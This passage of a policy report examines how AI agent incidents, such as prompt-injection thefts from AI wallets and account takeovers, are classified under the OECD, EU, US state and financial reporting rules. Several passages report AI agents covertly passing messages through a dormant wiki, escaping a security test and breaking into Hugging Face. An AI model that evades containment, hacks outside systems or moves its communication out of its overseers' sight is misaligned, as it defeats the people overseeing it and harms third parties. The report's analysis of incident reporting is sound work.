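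A record of what the shopper wanted is more useful. In March 2026 Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a system that combines the shopper's identity, the instructions and the result of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. PPC Land describes two versions, one for shoppers who are present to approve the cart and one for agents that buy on their own. Mastercard says shoppers, merchants and card issuers can all rely on the record as proof of authorization.

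Such a record could settle many disputes, but it prevents a loss only if somebody compares the purchase with the instructions before the payment goes through. That comparison is easy if the shopper asked for a particular coffee machine for under $200, but nearly impossible if the shopper asked for a nice birthday present. More precise instructions give better protection, but writing them takes some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

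For now, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney cited in the article thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The investment app Robinhood instead leaves the risk with the customer, but gives agents separate accounts with spending limits and a switch to shut them off, as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports. If a customer puts $200 in a separate account and the agent can't draw on anything else, a thief who tricks the agent can take at most $200, but the agent also can't pay a $300 bill.

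## How such incidents are classified and reported

Companies could set better limits for their agents if they knew how thieves got past other companies' limits, but much of this information becomes public only when someone volunteers it. Bankr's account of the Grok theft came from a developer's posts on X, and Cline chose to publish its post-mortem. Meta, however, wrote to Nebraska because a data-breach law required it to notify the state. Newer laws in Europe and three American states require some AI companies to report incidents, but they are poorly suited to cases where agents are tricked.

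### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which has entries on AIXBT, Freysa and the Grok theft. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the monitor gathers events from public sources.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's main distinction. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Four kinds of harm count:

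- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss

The Grok theft is an incident under these definitions because somebody lost money. Blue41's test on bunq's assistant is a hazard. The emails with hidden instructions and an $88,000 invoice are also hazards, unless an agent followed the instructions. The monitor doesn't always apply this distinction. It lists the web pages Zscaler found as an incident, although nobody has identified a victim.

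Perset and Aranda also define a *serious* incident, which for property is one that causes "serious harm". They set no threshold and leave each country to decide how much harm is serious. They allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which matters for a case like Instagram's, where thousands of people each lost one account.

### Malfunction, misuse or security breach

An AI-generated explanation in the OECD entry on the Grok theft attributes the loss to a "malfunction" and classifies it as harm to property. The property classification is right, but "malfunction" is doubtful because it normally means that a machine departed from its design. Bankr had designed its agent to obey posts from an account, and it did. The label leaves out the thief and the company's decision to treat a post as consent. The OECD monitor also uses the label for Lobstar Wilde's transfer, so anyone who searches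 for malfunctions will find a theft and an accident together.

"Misuse" at least implies a person with bad intentions. It describes the attacker's request to Grok fairly well, since the attacker was using Grok for a harmful purpose. It doesn't describe what happened at Bankr, whose agent was supposed to serve the wallet's holder. The thief didn't need to be a Bankr user, but a reader who saw only this label might conclude that Bankr should have screened its users more carefully.

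"Security breach" fits the result, because someone without permission moved the money. But it suggests a break-in, and the usual remedies for a break-in, such as changing passwords, would have done nothing here. The term would suit the AIXBT incident much better.

"Manipulation" is the most accurate available word, but the OECD's definition mentions only development, use and malfunction. The theft still qualifies for the monitor because "use" covers intentional misuse and the definition includes harm from two AI systems interacting. The choice of label affects what people learn from the entry. The explanation focuses on how the AI interpreted its input, which would lead a reader to look for a better model. It omits the block on Grok's replies that Bankr had accidentally removed.

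### Records of harm and records of weakness

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

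Nearly every entry includes a title, a date, a description, the system involved, its alleged deployer, and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. The database counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. Optional fields cover details such as the attacker's intent and how the system failed, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill these in inconsistently. Those fields would show whether someone had tricked the system, so the database is better for finding cases than for counting them by type.

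Security registers record weaknesses, whether or not anyone has suffered from them:

- **CVE** gives a number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from 2025 has one, although no source documents a customer who lost data.
- **MITRE ATLAS** catalogues the methods that attackers use against AI systems. Prompt injection is one of them, with direct and indirect versions.
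- **OWASP's top ten for agents**, published in December 2025, ranks general risks. Hijacking an agent's goal comes first, and the list also includes abuse of an agent's privileges and insecure communication between agents.

A programmer deciding whether to update a product needs the CVE entry, while an insurer working out what such flaws cost needs the incident record. The Cline case appears in both kinds of record, since the AI Incident Database has an entry on it and OSV lists the altered release as a dangerous package. The Grok theft fits a security register less well because the fault was one company's rule about whose posts to obey, so there is no update for other companies to install.

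Registers specifically for AI flaws are still small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023, along with 10 reports of concrete cases. A developer can't assume that a weakness is rare just because the database doesn't list it.

### The EU's rules on serious incidents

All of these registers depend on what people choose to disclose. The EU's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. In the text as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

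- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report such an incident to a national regulator, the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Bankr would therefore be the provider of its agent even if another company made the model. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure or involved a widespread breach of EU law. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's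 *Sharing of information on serious incidents*.

Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't name Article 73, so companies formally have to report already, but it is hard to say which companies before December 2027. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

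The later date won't help much with tricked agents anyway, because the list of sensitive uses includes policing, education and border control, but not cryptocurrency wallets, ordinary customer support, sorting bug reports or paying a bakery's invoices.

Companies also lack settled guidance on what counts as serious. The law required guidance by August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) published only a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that important terms in the definition are vague or undefined. For example, it is unclear whether a stolen wallet counts as "serious harm to property", since losing $174,000 would ruin some victims and hardly affect others.

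Under a separate duty in Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

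The early tests of Article 55 have involved failures with no attacker. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, making about 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI reported the incident, but the Commission wouldn't tell reporters when it had done so. Outside researchers had discovered the posts, and TNW points out that a duty to report is weak if the company doesn't notice the incident.

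In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One difficulty is that the EU AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents may not have to be reported.

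That exemption matters less for tricked agents, because thieves mostly attack products that are already on sale. The bigger problem with Article 55 is that the model's developer may never hear about the theft. The company that deployed the agent has the records of what the agent read and did, but Article 55 doesn't require it to tell anyone.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)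 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
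3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to bring out this behavior.

The theft from Grok's wallet would have had to be more than 5,700 times larger to reach $1 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk does include a model that commits "theft by false pretense" without meaningful human oversight, but only on that scale. The fourth kind requires no injury or loss, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who deceives a model.

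*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. California also requires incident reports from smaller frontier developers.

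Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in qualifies under these laws. It caused no injury and limited financial loss, and it isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI or that the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether an incident qualifies, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. A support chatbot that gives away accounts certainly doesn't qualify if a break-in by some of the world's most capable models might not.

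### Older duties that reach further

Laws written without AI agents in mind cover more of these cases, because they apply based on what was lost, regardless of how capable the model was.

**Data-breach laws.** Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must report a breach of personal data to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Every American state has its own breach law, with varying definitions and deadlines. California gives companies 30 days to notify the people affected.

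The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment companies, authorized cryptocurrency firms and other financial firms. They must report a major incident to their financial regulator within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one about a month later. To count as major, an incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve malicious access that could lead to data loss or pass two of several thresholds. One threshold is a cost to the firm of more than €100,000, which $174,000 would exceed.

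Since 2022, American banks have had to tell their federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it happened. The rule covers incidents that have materially disrupted a bank's operations or are reasonably likely to do so. A tricked agent that pays one thief doesn't disrupt the bank's operations, so the rule would apply only if the agent damaged the bank's systems.

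Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to give a first warning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident within 24 hours. The warning goes to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Three cases under each rule

The table shows how these rules would apply to the Grok theft, the Instagram takeovers and the altered Cline release if all three had happened in January 2027 and affected people in both the EU and the United States. The answers are interpretations of the rules, since no regulator has ruled on these cases.

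| Rule | $174,000 wallet theft | Takeover of up to 20,225 accounts | Altered software release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Perhaps the model's developer, to the AI Office | Perhaps Meta, if its own model ran the chatbot | Unlikely, because the harm was mild |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No | No | No |
| Data-breach laws | Probably not, because the thief took tokens and no personal data | Yes: Meta, to data-protection authorities, state attorneys general and users | Probably not, because Cline found no sign that anyone took user data |
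| DORA | Only if the wallet service is an authorized EU financial firm and the theft counts as major | No | Only a financial firm whose critical services suffered |
| US 36-hour rule | No | No | Only a bank whose operations suffered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, because the agent is an online service | Perhaps Meta, if the faulty reset system counts as part of its app | Yes: Cline, to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA |

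The wallet theft is the clearest example of someone tricking an AI agent out of money, but quite possibly nobody would have had to report it. DORA comes closest to requiring a report, but Bankr denied having custody of the wallet, and a firm that isn't liable for stolen tokens may not have to count them as its own loss. Similarly, if the bakery's agent paid a false invoice, the owner could go to the police or the bank, but no rule in the table would require it.

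The Instagram takeovers show how much an incident report depends on what the law requires. Breach laws mainly concern whose data leaked and how many people were affected. Meta provided that information, but its letter doesn't make clear whether the fault was in the model or in other software.

The reports also go to different places. Attorneys general would hear about the Instagram incident and cybersecurity agencies would hear about the Cline incident, but neither group has to tell the other or the AI Incident Database. The European Commission wants its serious-incident reports to match the OECD's framework, which would at least make them easier to compare.

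California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests, according to the enacted text on Counsel Stack. The public will see only an anonymized annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain very little because the reporting thresholds are so high.

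### What a useful report would contain

California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could fill in all four without revealing that a stranger had lied to its agent. A few more specific questions would fix this. Here they are with answers for the Grok theft:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
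| Whom was the system supposed to serve? | The holder of Grok's wallet |
| Who supplied the false or planted content, and through what channel? | An unknown X user, through Grok's public reply |
| What authority did the system have? | It could sign transfers from the wallet |
| Which check was missing? | The block on Grok's replies, which Bankr lost in a rewrite, and an effective limit on the payment |
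| What did the victim lose? | 3 billion DRB, worth about $174,000. Bankr reported that 80 percent came back |
| What supports these answers? | Blockchain records for the transfer, and mostly the developer's statements for the rest |

The first two answers distinguish manipulation from misuse and accidents, so nobody has to choose between "malfunction" and "breach". The questions about authority and missing checks are the most useful to other companies, which can look for the same gap in their own systems. Even if a company doesn't know who the attacker was, it should know what its agent was allowed to do.

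These answers would also improve the statistics, because the Agent Incident Registry and ROGUE-AI have to infer causes from news articles and advisories. A company's own records would settle many of the uncertain cases.

### The case against compulsory reports

Cost is the most obvious objection to mandatory reporting. For a small business, finding out whether a lie or a bug caused a bad payment could cost more than the payment. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and other business groups wanted changes. Legislators had already narrowed the bill considerably, partly by requiring reports of some kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm.

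This is a good reason to exempt small losses, but a weak one for setting the limit at $1 billion. A threshold like DORA's €100,000, or a few hundred people affected, would exempt the bakery and still cover the Grok wallet and Instagram incidents. It would also be easier to apply than a word like "serious". The duty to report should fall mainly on the company that deployed the agent, since it has the records. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple first notice when a full report would distract from repairs, and periodic reports for less urgent events.

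A more serious objection is that a report may describe a flaw that attackers can still exploit. The details can leak before the flaw is fixed, as they apparently did at Cline. A government office that collected many such descriptions would be an attractive target for thieves. Confidential reports reduce this risk, but if they stay confidential, other companies with the same flaw don't learn about it.

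A reasonable compromise is to require a prompt private report and to publish the technical details after the repair or at a set deadline, whichever comes first, so that a slow company can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Cline, for example, acted only after publication.

Compulsory reports could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reports by doing fewer of them, as Arnold and Llerena warn. Similarly, a deployer could avoid reports by keeping poor records of what its agent reads. The remedy is to require the records as well. For the most capable models, companies that sign the EU's code of practice already agree to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under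 the EU AI Act*. But storing an agent's inputs creates another risk, because they include customers' private messages, and their theft would be the kind of data breach that companies already have to report.
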